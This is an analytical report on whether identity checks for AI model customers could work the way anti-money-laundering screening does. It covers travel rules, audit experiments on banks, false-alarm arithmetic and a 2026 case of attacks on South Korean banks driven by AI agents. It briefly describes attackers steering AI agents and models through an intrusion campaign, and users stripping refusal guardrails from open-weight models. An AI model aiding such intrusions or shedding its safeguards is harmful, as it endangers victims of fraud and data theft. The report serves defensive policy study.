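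The program in Leeds might qualify as a constrained product if technicians could only submit an attachment and receive a fixed kind of report, but not if they could also type questions to the model. The software company would have to explain what the program does and who uses it, and name the company officer who signs off on the application. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A company that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the programme.

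This avoids much of the identity problem, because Anthropic doesn't need to know as much about a technician who can't steer the model. A remittance firm can't restrict its customers in the same way, since they would have no use for a service that didn't let them choose where the money went. The drawback is that clients can't ask follow-up questions, which are often the most useful part of working with a model.

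Anthropic has users of other companies' platforms apply to it directly for verification, rather than relying on the platform's identity checks. The platform gives the customer an enrolment link, and the customer signs in to Anthropic's verification portal to apply. This is closer to a bank interviewing the cleaner directly than to a principal trusting its agent.

OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell their access, build it into a product or otherwise pass it to outsiders. A company that already runs a product on OpenAI's models must restrict Daybreak to separate projects for internal work. OpenAI refers companies to its Daybreak Partner Program if they want to serve outside users. It also offers Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock, so it objects only to intermediaries it hasn't approved.

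OpenAI's rules are less clear about consultancies. Users may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, as most professional testers do. But OpenAI says Daybreak is for "approved internal use only", so a consultant who tests a client's network and hands over a written report would be wise to ask OpenAI first. Anthropic's rules plainly require separate approval for this work.

The US government's 2024 proposal on cloud customers came closest to the financial approach. According to the law firm Baker Botts (2024), it would have made American cloud providers responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance with the identity rules. Each provider would have had to certify its own programme and its resellers' programmes to the government every year. A provider with 200 foreign resellers would have needed a way to inspect them, as Western Union should have inspected its agents.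 By contrast, a developer that breaks its own resale policy to keep a profitable customer may face no penalty unless it also breaks a law.

### Would a travel rule work for AI?

Under an AI travel rule, the company that deals with the user would verify the user's identity and attach some information to each request. Every other company in the chain would have to pass that information on unchanged. If the chain started where the user gives an instruction, as it does under the FATF's revision, the software company would be responsible for the technician's details. It could let the hospital vouch for its staff, since the hospital has already seen their passports.

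By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic already let software companies attach an opaque user identifier to each request, so that the AI developer could tell which user was causing trouble without learning a name. But the software company creates the identifier, and nothing requires it to check an identity document first. The same person can also have a different identifier in every product.

A shared identifier would be most useful when somebody divides a harmful project among several products. If a criminal asks three programs that use the same developer's model for three parts of an attack, the developer sees traffic from three unrelated companies. If all of that traffic carried the same verified identifier, the developer could put the parts together, or refuse a person it had already banned. The three companies would need to use the same verification service, or services that gave each person the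 same identifier. A criminal who sent each part to a different developer would still escape notice unless the developers compared their records.

The rule would do little against a dishonest reseller. The Los Angeles agent's transfers also carried identifying details, many of them false. A reseller that already breaks the developer's terms could invent users, or attach one honest person's identifier to a thousand customers' requests. The developer would still have to monitor its resellers, for example by testing their identity checks and looking for identifiers that are active around the clock.

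It is also unclear whose identity should accompany an automated request. The hospital's program might scan 10,000 emails overnight while nobody is at work. The hospital could give the name of the technician who set it up, but that person may have since left. For routine work of this kind, the hospital's name would probably be more useful to the developer.

A company could pass on a customer's risk rating instead of their identity, which sounds more private but would be harder to use. AI companies have no common formula for risk, so two of them could rate the same customer differently. A reseller would also have a reason to rate its customers as low-risk, since those with high ratings might be refused more often and move to a competitor. The travel rule avoids this problem by requiring firms to pass on facts such as names and addresses, from which the next firm can make its own assessment.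 An AI company could similarly state what it had checked, such as a passport or an employer's confirmation, and when.

The most promising version would probably cover only requests for restricted capabilities and work like the exemption for card purchases. Each request would carry a number and the name of the company that verified the user, and that company would keep the identity documents. The police could then ask the company for the user's name, with a warrant if the law required one. A technician who used the hospital's program to summarise a meeting would not need a number.

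### The cost in privacy and competition

If requests included users' full names, the developer would have information that is now divided among several companies. At present, the hospital knows who the technician is, and the developer may know what somebody at the hospital asked. Combining the two is tolerable when the question is about an email attachment, but much worse when a patient uses a mental-health app and the developer receives the patient's name with every message. A thief or a court could then obtain both the name and the messages from one place.

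Replacing the customer's name with a number would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it. People often mention their town, job or family in conversation, which could identify them, and a number that stayed the same across products would let a developer link someone's use of a mental-health app to their legal questions and job applications. Using a different number for each product would prevent this, but it would also stop the developer from recognising a criminal who had divided an attack among three products. Limiting the rule to restricted capabilities would at least spare most people this trade-off.

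The rule could also hurt the companies between the developer and the user. A Western Union agent sells Western Union's service, so Western Union learns little about a rival when it receives the customers' details. The software company in Leeds, however, sells its own product, and the developer of its model may offer a competing one. With names on every request, the developer would know which hospitals had bought the program, how many technicians used it and how often. It could then offer a lower price to the hospitals that used it most. An independent verification service could keep the names from the developer, but software companies would have to pay for it, and the expense would burden a company with five employees more than Microsoft.

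Anthropic's enrolment links raise a smaller version of the same problem. With them, Anthropic does not have to trust another platform's identity checks, but it also learns which of that platform's customers do security work.

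## How well has customer screening worked against money laundering?

Customer screening gives investigators useful records, but there is little evidence that it keeps determined criminals out. When researchers posed as customers who wanted anonymous companies, nearly half of the firms that replied failed to ask for proper identification. Governments probably recover less than 1% of criminal money worldwide, while compliance costs businesses hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Some honest people have also lost access to financial services because of screening.

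### Asking for an anonymous company

Much of what people know about customer checks comes from scandals or from firms' descriptions of their own procedures. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested the checks by posing as customers. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that set up companies for a fee, across 182 countries. A company with an unidentified owner is useful to criminals because an investigator who traces dirty money to it can get no further. Each email came from one of 21 invented consultants who wanted a company and some confidentiality, and most of the emails asked which identity documents the firm would need.

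The researchers randomly chose which kind of email each firm received. The low-risk version came from a consultant in a country such as Sweden or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the consultant lived in a country such as Uzbekistan and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of a country such as Lebanon or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

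Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID, including 22% that asked for no identification at all. One firm offered the supposed terrorist financier an anonymous company for an extra $25.

The table shows the results outside the main American sample, which the researchers analysed separately.

| Firm's response | Low-risk customer | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk |
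|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 45% | 54% | 58% |
| Refused | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Asked for certified identification | 19% | 15% | 15% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 16% | 14% | 11% |
| Asked for no identification | 9% | 9% | 5% |

Firms replied less often to risky customers, and they made the supposed terrorist financier fewer offers of an untraceable company. But the firms that replied hardly adjusted their checks to the risk. About 34% of them asked the low-risk customer for certified identification, compared with 33% for the customer who posed a corruption risk and 37% for the one who posed a terrorism risk. Under the risk-based approach, the last two figures should have been much higher.

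Firms in tax havens screened customers better than firms in developed countries. On average, a customer would have had to approach 25 firms in tax havens before one offered an untraceable company, but only about eight in developed countries. Firms in the United States did particularly badly. The country didn't license or regulate them at the time, so the experiment partly measured what happens when nobody enforces an international standard. Several countries that did regulate these firms had near-perfect records.

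Telling firms about the standard made little difference. When the email mentioned enforcement by the IRS, the share of American firms that offered a company without requiring identification fell from 11% to 8%.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had passed new laws on company ownership, and found no improvement (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). Firms asked for certified identification in response to 5.6% of the emails, down from 9.7% a decade earlier, and offered a company without asking for any identification in response to 10%, up from 8.7%. The second experiment used a different list of firms, so the decline may not be real. The researchers also found that countries with stricter laws had done somewhat better in the first experiment, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation.

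### Asking for a bank account

An anonymous company is much more useful to a launderer if it has a bank account. Findley, Nielson and Sharman therefore set up about a dozen real companies and sent some 5,000 banks more than 15,000 emails asking about accounts. About 23% of the emails got a reply, according to a draft of their study, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021).

The companies came from countries with different reputations for financial crime. Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison. Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh were used to signal corruption, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles to signal tax evasion, and Pakistan to signal terrorist financing. Some emails also said that the owner would not reveal his identity.

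Banks were more likely to refuse if the customer came from Pakistan or demanded secrecy. The corruption signal led to fewer replies, but it made no significant difference to how often banks refused or asked for the owner's identification. Banks were less likely to ask for this identification if the company came from a tax haven.

The banks also gave a company with a turnover of $30 million much the same treatment as one with $500,000. This counts against the cynical explanation that banks ignore risk when the customer is rich enough. The researchers think bank staff follow a standard routine for new accounts, which leaves little room for judging individual customers.

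That routine doesn't always identify the right person. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reported that about a third of the replies asking for identification did not say it had to be the owner's, so an employee's passport might have been enough.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman have described these results in different ways. The 2021 draft called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk", and their summary of the published article, *Banking bad?* (2024), concluded that the rules "don't work". The abstract for their *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* is milder, calling banks "moderately responsive to risk" but saying the effects were small. This milder description seems fairer, since banks did refuse the most alarming customers more often.

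An email enquiry is also only the first step towards an account. The experiment didn't test whether a bank would have asked harder questions before opening one, or noticed suspicious payments later. But there is other evidence that banks neglect the later checks. In 2011, the UK regulator found that more than half of the banks it examined had failed to make the required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some excused this by saying that a customer came "from a respectable family".

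Neither experiment tested remittance shops or currency exchangers. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, suspect that American money service businesses comply less well than banks. A bank's main regulator also checks its anti-laundering controls, whereas the IRS supervises money service businesses, and reports suggest it does so badly.

### How much criminal money governments recover

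The most widely quoted estimate comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) report *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), which combined earlier studies. It estimated that criminal proceeds worldwide were about $2.1 trillion in 2009, that $1.6 trillion of this was available for laundering through the financial system, and that governments seized or froze "probably around 0.2%" of the laundered money.

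If authorities seized 0.2% of $1.6 trillion in criminal money, they took about $3.2 billion. The $1.6 trillion estimate is very uncertain because criminals hide their income. UNODC gave a range of 2.1% to 4% of the world's economic output, or roughly $1.2 trillion to $2.4 trillion. But $3.2 billion is less than 0.3% of any amount in that range, so even a large error in the estimate wouldn't much change the conclusion that authorities seized a very small share.

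Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, was even more pessimistic, estimating that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than 100 times what governments recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures. Governments intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and another $8 billion on penalties. Pol warned that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings can't be definitive.

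European figures are higher but still small. In 2016, Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that member states confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits. In 2023, it reported that they had seized an average of €4.1 billion a year in 2020 and 2021, less than 2% of organised crime's estimated proceeds.

The global figure of about $3 billion may be out of date. According to Judge and Kashyap, the IRS's criminal investigators reported seizing $7.7 billion over three years in cases where a financial firm had filed a report on the main suspect. That is nearly $2.6 billion a year from one American agency, although a few very large cryptocurrency seizures probably account for much of it. Even if the true global figure were $10 billion, that would be only 0.6% of UNODC's estimate for 2009.

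These figures also don't isolate the effect of customer checks, because they include money that police recover in other ways, such as by searching a drug dealer's house.

### What the system costs

The usual source for compliance costs is a survey by LexisNexis. According to Judge and Kashyap, LexisNexis estimated that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, up from $214 billion in 2020. LexisNexis sells compliance software, so it has some interest in a high estimate, and the total covers more than money laundering. Firms also find these costs hard to separate from the costs of other compliance work, because the same staff and computers often do both.

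Dividing $274 billion by $3.2 billion gives a cost of about $86 for every dollar recovered. The two figures come from different years, so the ratio is rough. It also treats confiscated money as the only benefit and leaves out any crime that screening deters.

The number of suspicious activity reports has grown even faster than the costs. American firms filed just over 60,000 in 1996, 280,000 in 2002, 1.7 million in 2014 and 3.6 million in 2022, or nearly 10,000 a day. Judge and Kashyap could not tell how much of the growth came from more fraud, better detection, or firms protecting themselves by reporting anything doubtful.

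Reporting too many customers can make the system worse, because investigators can no longer tell which ones a bank really suspects. The economist Előd Takáts compared this to crying wolf in 2007.

### Do investigators use the reports?

Estimates of the reports' usefulness seem to contradict each other.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, 2018 | Suspicious activity reports from a sample of large banks that led law enforcement to contact the bank | About 4% |
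| Government Accountability Office (GAO), 2024 | Currency transaction reports from 2014 to 2023 that law enforcement had looked at | About 5% |
| GAO survey of staff at six federal agencies, covering 2015 to 2018 | Staff who had used firms' reports in investigations | 72% |
| IRS criminal investigators, 2023 | Cases recommended for prosecution in which a firm had filed a report on the main suspect | More than 83% |

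The low numbers are based on reports and the high numbers on investigators or cases, so they can all be true. An investigator with a suspect's name may find three useful reports among millions. The rest will count as unused, though nobody can know in advance which three will be useful.

The 4% is probably too low as a measure of use, since an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank. The 83% is probably too high as a measure of help, because it counts any related report. A shop owner who deposits a lot of cash may have dozens of routine reports on file that have nothing to do with the crime under investigation.

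Judge and Kashyap describe how the reports helped with a new problem. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FinCEN searched about 7,000 reports and found 454 with transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, senior officials or people under sanctions. It used those 454 reports to tell banks how these people were trying to hide their assets, for example by sending money to their children.

### The case for deterrence

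Defenders of the system can reply that seizures are a poor measure of success. Judge and Kashyap point out that a bad system may seize a lot of money because there is so much crime, while a system that deterred every criminal would seize nothing.

There is little direct evidence of how much the rules deter crime, although the logic behind them is sound. Measuring the effect would require knowing how much crime there would be without the rules, and nearly every country now has them. Pol complains that governments never set measurable targets for reducing crime. The rules probably make laundering more expensive, since criminals have to pay for couriers, false documents and shell companies. But a drug trafficker with large profits can afford these, and nobody has good figures on how many people give up crime because of the cost.

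A better sign of deterrence comes from tax. In 2009, the IRS offered lower penalties to Americans who disclosed secret offshore accounts. More than 100,000 people eventually used this and related programmes, and they paid over $11 billion. Judge and Kashyap treat this mainly as evidence of how much the system had missed. It also suggests that people respond when they think they are likely to be caught, though many who used the programmes were probably reacting to American prosecutions of Swiss banks rather than to customer checks.

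The evidence that records help investigations is stronger, because it comes from the people who use those records. Judge and Kashyap conclude that the current regime is clearly better than having no rules but achieves far less than it could.

### What the FATF has found

The FATF's assessments show a similar gap between laws and practice. In April 2022, the FATF reported that countries had satisfactorily implemented 76% of its Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed scored low or moderate for how well their banks and other firms prevented laundering. In November 2025, it said more than 80% of countries scored low or moderate for recovering criminal assets.

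In 2019 David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate", according to Findley, Gullo and colleagues. He thought that checks too often became a "tick-box process", in which people complete the form because their supervisor expects it. The experiments led to much the same conclusion.

The FATF's scores are expert judgements and don't measure how much laundering the rules prevent. Judge and Kashyap note that countries' representatives at the FATF are often deeply involved in the system they assess. These representatives seem to have little reason to exaggerate its failures, which makes the low scores more convincing.

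### Remittance firms that lost their banks

Customer checks can also push honest businesses out of the banking system. A remittance firm's account may earn its bank very little but could lead to a huge fine. In December 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures in its controls on money laundering and sanctions. The settlement gave other banks good reason to reassess their riskier customers.

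In May 2013, Barclays told about 250 money service businesses in the United Kingdom that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest firm sending money to Somalia. Barclays said it was concerned that some of these businesses lacked proper checks and could unknowingly help criminals or terrorists. Dahabshiil won a court order that temporarily kept its account open. The two companies settled in 2014, and Dahabshiil moved to other banks.

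Similarly, Merchants Bank of California closed its Somali remittance firms' accounts in February 2015, after its regulator ordered it in 2014 to improve its controls. The bank had handled most of the transfers from the United States to Somalia.

Somalia had almost no ordinary banks, and aid agencies estimated that its people received about $1.3 billion a year from relatives abroad, more than the country got in aid. Families used the money for food, school fees and medicine. A bank in London could avoid a small risk by closing one money transfer company's account, but this made it harder for thousands of families to receive the money.

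Some money kept moving despite the bank account closures. When the GAO studied remittances to Somalia and three other fragile countries in 2018, all 12 firms it interviewed had lost bank accounts or faced restrictions on them in the previous ten years. Some had started moving cash physically, which is more dangerous for the couriers and leaves investigators with fewer records.

Somalia was an extreme case, but remittance firms elsewhere also lost bank accounts. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 28% of remittance firms and 45% of their agents said they no longer had access to bank accounts. Firms that had lost an account may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

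In 2023, the US Treasury concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop customers. Customer checks were also a cause, and the two are connected because every extra check makes a small account less profitable.

### People without documents

Customer screening can also exclude people who lack the required documents. The World Bank estimates that more than 800 million people have no official identity document, most of them in poor countries. Others have an identity document but no proof of address, for example because they share a rented room and the bills are in someone else's name.

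Such people are very different from the customers in the experiments. A firm that asks every customer for the same papers will keep out a farmer without a birth certificate more reliably than a launderer with a professionally formed company and someone else's passport.

The FATF followed its February 2025 revision with non-binding guidance on financial inclusion that June. The guidance explains how countries can use simpler checks where the risk is lower, such as by allowing limited accounts that need less identification. India, for instance, lets people open a "small account" with a photograph and a signature. The customer can't keep more than 50,000 rupees in it or withdraw more than 10,000 rupees a month, so a launderer who used one would need centuries to move $1 million through it. After a year, the account stays open only if the customer shows that they have applied for an official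 document.

The FATF has also said since 2014 that banks should judge customers case by case instead of dropping whole groups. This had little obvious effect on banks, probably because they were more afraid of their regulators. The 2025 revision warns supervisors about overcompliance, which may help, but a bank will still lose more from one scandal than it can earn from a poor customer's account.

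### The $200 order at the Mexican border

In March 2025, FinCEN issued an order that cut the cash-reporting threshold near the Mexican border to $200, hoping to learn more about drug cartels' cash. The order was due to last from April to September.

A $200 threshold covers many ordinary customers. It applies to cash a shop pays out as well as cash it takes in, so the shop would have to report somebody cashing a weekly pay cheque and record their address, occupation and taxpayer or passport number. If a shop had 100 such customers a day and each report took ten minutes, it would spend nearly 17 hours a day on reports.

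Novedades y Servicios, a small San Diego firm that cashes cheques and sends money abroad, was one of the businesses that sued. The businesses feared the cost of the paperwork, and also that customers would go elsewhere rather than hand over their details. The judges protected only the businesses that had sued, so their competitors still had to comply.

The order was also weak in practice because it covered only particular postal codes. A cartel's courier could drive to a shop outside them, which would be harder for an elderly customer without a car. FinCEN gave little explanation in the order for choosing $200.

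Raising the threshold to $1,000 in September exempted most ordinary remittances, which are usually a few hundred dollars, but the order still covered far more transactions than the national rule. FinCEN does not appear to have published figures on how many launderers the extra reports exposed, so it is hard to say whether either threshold was worth the extra reporting.

### What to expect from identity checks on AI customers

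The experiments measured how banks and company-formation firms respond to an email, and these firms rarely adjusted their checks to the customer. AI and cloud companies may well do the same, asking every applicant for the same documents, accepting those with tidy paperwork and refusing a few who look obviously dangerous. This is only an inference, and companies with a specialist review team might do better.

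AI companies and governments could test how well their own screening works by copying the experiments done in finance. A government could send invented applicants with different risk profiles to several AI companies and count how many are accepted. It should include honest applicants with unusual documents, since the companies may be turning them away without knowing it. Two decades passed between the founding of the FATF in 1989 and the first experiment on this scale in finance, but AI companies could start much sooner.

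Enforcement will probably matter more than the wording of the rules. American firms responded somewhat to the IRS, but reminding firms elsewhere of possible penalties under the FATF's standard had no clear effect. The difference was modest and was found in a single industry, but it fits the good results in countries that regulated these firms. A voluntary promise by AI companies to check their customers, without inspections, would be closer to the arrangement that worked badly.

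Surveys and court cases show that banks dropped remittance firms, but no comparable figures exist for AI. AI companies have a similar incentive to refuse customers who bring in little money and could cause a scandal. A company may lose very little by refusing a freelance security researcher in Nairobi, even if the researcher would have done useful work. Companies that already limit their strictest programmes to organisations exclude some such freelancers by design.

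Investigators are likely to benefit more from good, searchable records than from a large number of reports. American investigators value being able to look up a suspect in the reports firms send them, even though they never read most of those reports. An AI company that kept reliable identity records and answered lawful requests quickly might provide much of the same benefit without reporting thousands of harmless users. Nobody has tested this approach for AI, and it would help only after the police had a suspect.

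## How does AI misuse differ from money laundering?

Money laundering usually follows a crime and continues for years, so customer records can help investigators even when the first check fails. Someone who misuses AI often hasn't committed the crime yet and may need to succeed only once. Dangerous users are also so rare that a check on everyone would mostly flag harmless people.

Identity checks are therefore most useful for keeping banned companies from renting chips and for investigating fraud. They are less useful against hackers, who can switch to downloadable models that are only months behind the best ones. For biological weapons, the customer checks that DNA manufacturers carry out are a closer precedent than those of remittance shops.

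### Help that comes before the crime

Money laundering usually follows another crime, such as a drug sale or a bribe. The police can work backwards from the transfer to that crime, and a clerk can ask for proof of where the money came from. But someone who asks an AI model how to make a poison may not have hurt anybody yet, so there may be no victim to complain, and no document can prove what the person will do with the answer.

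The timing also gives AI companies a chance to prevent harm that remittance firms rarely have. Refusing to help a poisoner might save the victim, while blocking a transfer doesn't undo the drug sale. The contrast isn't complete, though, because laundered profits pay for the next shipment of drugs, and criminals also use AI after a crime. The hacker who attacked South Korean banks in autumn 2026 asked an AI assistant where to sell the stolen data.

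### Terrorist financing

Of the crimes a remittance firm has to look for, terrorist financing most resembles AI misuse. The money moves before the crime, it may come from an ordinary salary, and the sums are often small. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost $400,000 to $500,000, according to the commission that investigated them, but a 2015 study by a Norwegian defence institute found that about three quarters of 40 jihadist plots in Europe had cost less than $10,000. The 2001 hijackers opened American bank accounts in their own names, and no bank reported them as suspicious before the attacks. The commission's staff thought that the banks had no good reason to, even in hindsight. The bank records did help investigators trace the plot's funding afterwards. Identity checks on AI users could easily do the same, producing accurate records that help only after people have died. An AI developer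 has an advantage over those banks, though, because a customer's questions can reveal much more about a plan than payments for rent and flying lessons.

### One success may be enough

A gang that launders money every month can be caught on any of its transfers. If a firm has a 10% chance of noticing each transfer, its chance of noticing at least one of 12 is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. At the same detection rate, an AI developer has only a 10% chance of noticing a customer who needs a single harmful answer.

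Missing one offender could also do far more harm in AI misuse than in money laundering. If a bank misses one launderer, the harm is serious but limited, and it grows roughly with the amount of money. One successful biological attack aided by AI could kill a great many people. A system that stops most makers of biological weapons might therefore still fail to prevent a disaster, even though the same success rate would be an excellent result against money laundering.

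However, hardly anyone could carry out a biological attack with one answer. As OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) puts it, "Biology is physical", and progress depends on laboratories and materials as well as knowledge. A novice would probably need months of coaching and several purchases, any of which might attract attention, though an expert who lacks only one step might need far less help. Many other kinds of AI misuse, such as dating fraud, are as repetitive as laundering.

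### Answers can't be frozen

A bank can freeze an account, and a court can order the return of the money in it, but nobody can take back information. Once a customer has a model's instructions for breaking into a network, they can copy them, and banning the account only prevents further questions.

In practice, governments recover well under 1% of criminal money, so the advantage on the financial side is smaller than it sounds. Computing power is also easier to withdraw than a model's answer, since a cloud provider can cut a customer off at any time. If the provider discovers three weeks into a nine-week training run that the customer is a banned company, it can stop the run. The customer may have saved a copy of the partly trained model, but will have to find other chips to finish training it.

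### What a passport can't reveal

Remittance firms know little about their customers' intentions, but they can check a customer's name against sanctions lists and lists of people in prominent public positions. Someone planning a first crime is unlikely to be on any list. OpenAI noticed the Tumbler Ridge shooter before the attack because of what she wrote, and checking her passport would have revealed nothing more that was alarming.

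Good credentials don't rule out misuse either. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have qualified for almost any trusted access programme.

The best reply is that identity checks can deter people even if the checks don't reveal what they intend. A customer who has shown a passport knows that the police could find them. The open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, from June 2026, makes this argument about people who order DNA: "Awareness of traceability itself deters misuse." That is plausible for a student or an employee with a career to lose, but much less so for someone who expects to die in the attack or who lives in a country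 that won't extradite them.

Criminals can also use someone else's identity. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) reported that hands-on intrusions into financial institutions rose 43% worldwide in two years, as attackers exploited "trusted identities", among other weaknesses. If verified AI accounts can do more than ordinary ones, thieves will have more reason to steal them.

### Why checking everyone produces so many false alarms

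Suppose an AI company has 10 million customers, 100 of whom are dangerous. Its check flags 90% of the dangerous customers and 1% of the others, which would be very good for a test of intentions.

The check flags 90 of the 100 dangerous people. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 100,000 people, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct. If staff spent an hour on each alarm, the company would need about 50 people working full-time for a year, and they would spend nearly all of that time investigating harmless customers. For even half the alarms to be correct, the check could flag no more than nine in every million harmless customers.

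Real companies can be much larger. OpenAI says more than 900 million people use its products each week, and 1% of them would be more than nine million people.

The company can do better by checking only customers who ask for a hazardous capability, such as help with attacking networks or modifying viruses. Suppose 20,000 customers ask for one, including 80 of the 100 dangerous ones.

| | Check all customers | Check those who ask for hazardous help |
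|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Dangerous customers among them | 100 | 80 |
| Dangerous customers flagged | 90 | 72 |
| Harmless customers flagged | About 100,000 | About 200 |
| Correct alarms | 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 4 |
| Dangerous customers missed | 10 | 28 |

A small team could investigate the roughly 270 alarms in the last column, but the company would miss 28 dangerous customers instead of 10. That may be acceptable, since 20 of the 28 never asked for the hazardous capability and still have an ordinary model that is supposed to refuse dangerous requests. It would be a bad trade-off if those 20 had found a way around the refusals.

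The 1% error rate is probably too low an estimate for the smaller group, because a virologist looks more like a bioweapon maker than someone asking for cooking recipes does. If the check flagged 10% of the harmless specialists, it would produce about 2,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 29 would be correct. Checking only the smaller group would still be far better than checking everyone.

The same arithmetic applies to financial firms, but more of their customers are criminals. If 10,000 of 10 million customers were launderers, the original check would produce 9,000 correct alarms and 99,900 false ones, so about one in 12 alarms would be correct. These numbers are invented, but launderers are surely much more common than people trying to build biological weapons.

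A false alarm that leads only to a request for a passport is a nuisance, but 100,000 mistaken reports to the police would be much worse.

### Which kinds of misuse can identity checks affect?

The table gives a rough judgement for five kinds of AI misuse. Nobody has measured these effects.

| Misuse | Does a check deter it? | Does it cause delay? | Does it help afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Some amateurs and insiders | Yes, often by months | Sometimes, unless the account was stolen |
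| Biological weapon | Perhaps | Yes, especially for novices | Too late for the victims, but it might prevent a second attack |
| Fraud | A little | A little | Yes |
| Distillation | Hardly | Yes, by making accounts harder to get | A little, by identifying the rival |
| Training by a prohibited party | Yes, if the company also wants lawful business | Yes | Yes, for penalties and later refusals |

Identity checks are best suited to stopping training by a prohibited party, because the law bans these customers for who they are. A provider that learns its customer belongs to a banned company doesn't have to guess what the company intends. The training run may also take months, which gives the provider time to find out who owns the customer. The main weakness is that a banned company can use a shell company with a convincing owner.

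Fraud is the form of AI misuse most like laundering. A fraudster needs many victims, leaves behind many messages and eventually has to collect money, so investigators can combine the AI company's records with those of a bank or remittance firm. An identity check at sign-up may do little to prevent fraud, since fraudsters tend to be good at obtaining other people's documents.

Identity checks can make distillation slower and more expensive, but they can't recover the answers that a rival has already used for training. A foreign developer also may not care much about breaking an American company's terms of service.

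Identity checks are useful against cyberattacks and biological weapons mostly because they cause delay. A hacker who can't get the best model may use a worse one, make more mistakes and give the victim time to fix the flaw. A novice without expert help may give up on a biological weapon. But in both cases, the delay lasts only until somebody can get the same help without an identity check.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

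A series of attacks between late September and early October 2026 gives some idea of what an identity check might add. CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker stole data from several financial firms, including Shinhan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank, which reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people respectively, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). The attacker got into one bank through a service that brokers use to follow loan applications, and into another through a system that lets staff work from their phones.

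The attacker mainly used ARTEX, an AI tool for testing networks that was developed in China and is free to download. ARTEX needs a language model to direct it, and the main one was DeepSeek v4.1-flash, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker also ran Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

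An identity check would have had a different effect on each part of this collection.

- ARTEX has no customers to check, since anyone can download it.
- The attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, according to CrowdStrike's findings as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). If DeepSeek had asked for identification, it would have learned who the reseller was.
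- GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so the attacker could have run it without Zhipu's involvement.
- A strict check might have kept the attacker away from Grok, but two other models would have remained.
- It is unclear whether Anthropic's own models did any of the work. Coker reports that the attacker asked Claude for help in finding Telegram groups that trade in stolen data. Bot Mutiny notes, however, that the findings don't specify which model answered in the other Claude Code sessions.

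A check by one company would therefore probably not have prevented the attacks. It might have slowed them if it had forced the attacker to switch to a worse model.

CrowdStrike found the attacker's AI conversations in folders left open on the internet. In one conversation, the user asked for a security researcher's CV, giving an age of 26 and a university in Guangdong, China. Avis (2026) argues in *Papers at the Front Door* that a register of AI users would have been no better for identifying the suspect after the attacks, because the suspect "was hiding behind nothing at all".

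This goes a little too far. Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, reported that CrowdStrike thinks the details probably belong to the attacker but can't confirm the link. A CV can contain invented details or describe somebody else. A verified account could have helped confirm the suspect's identity or clear an innocent person, if the reseller had checked its customers honestly. But Avis is right that investigators got their best lead from the attacker's carelessness. They would still need the Chinese authorities' help to make an arrest.

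Financial checks might have helped later. If the attacker sold the data, the buyer's payment could have passed through a firm that had checked its customer's identity.

### Moving to open-weight models

An open-weight model is the simplest way around an identity check, because users can run it without a provider that could verify who they are. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove those guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. The effectiveness of identity checks on closed models therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind them.

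By most measures, the best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that they had been an average of four months behind in general ability since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

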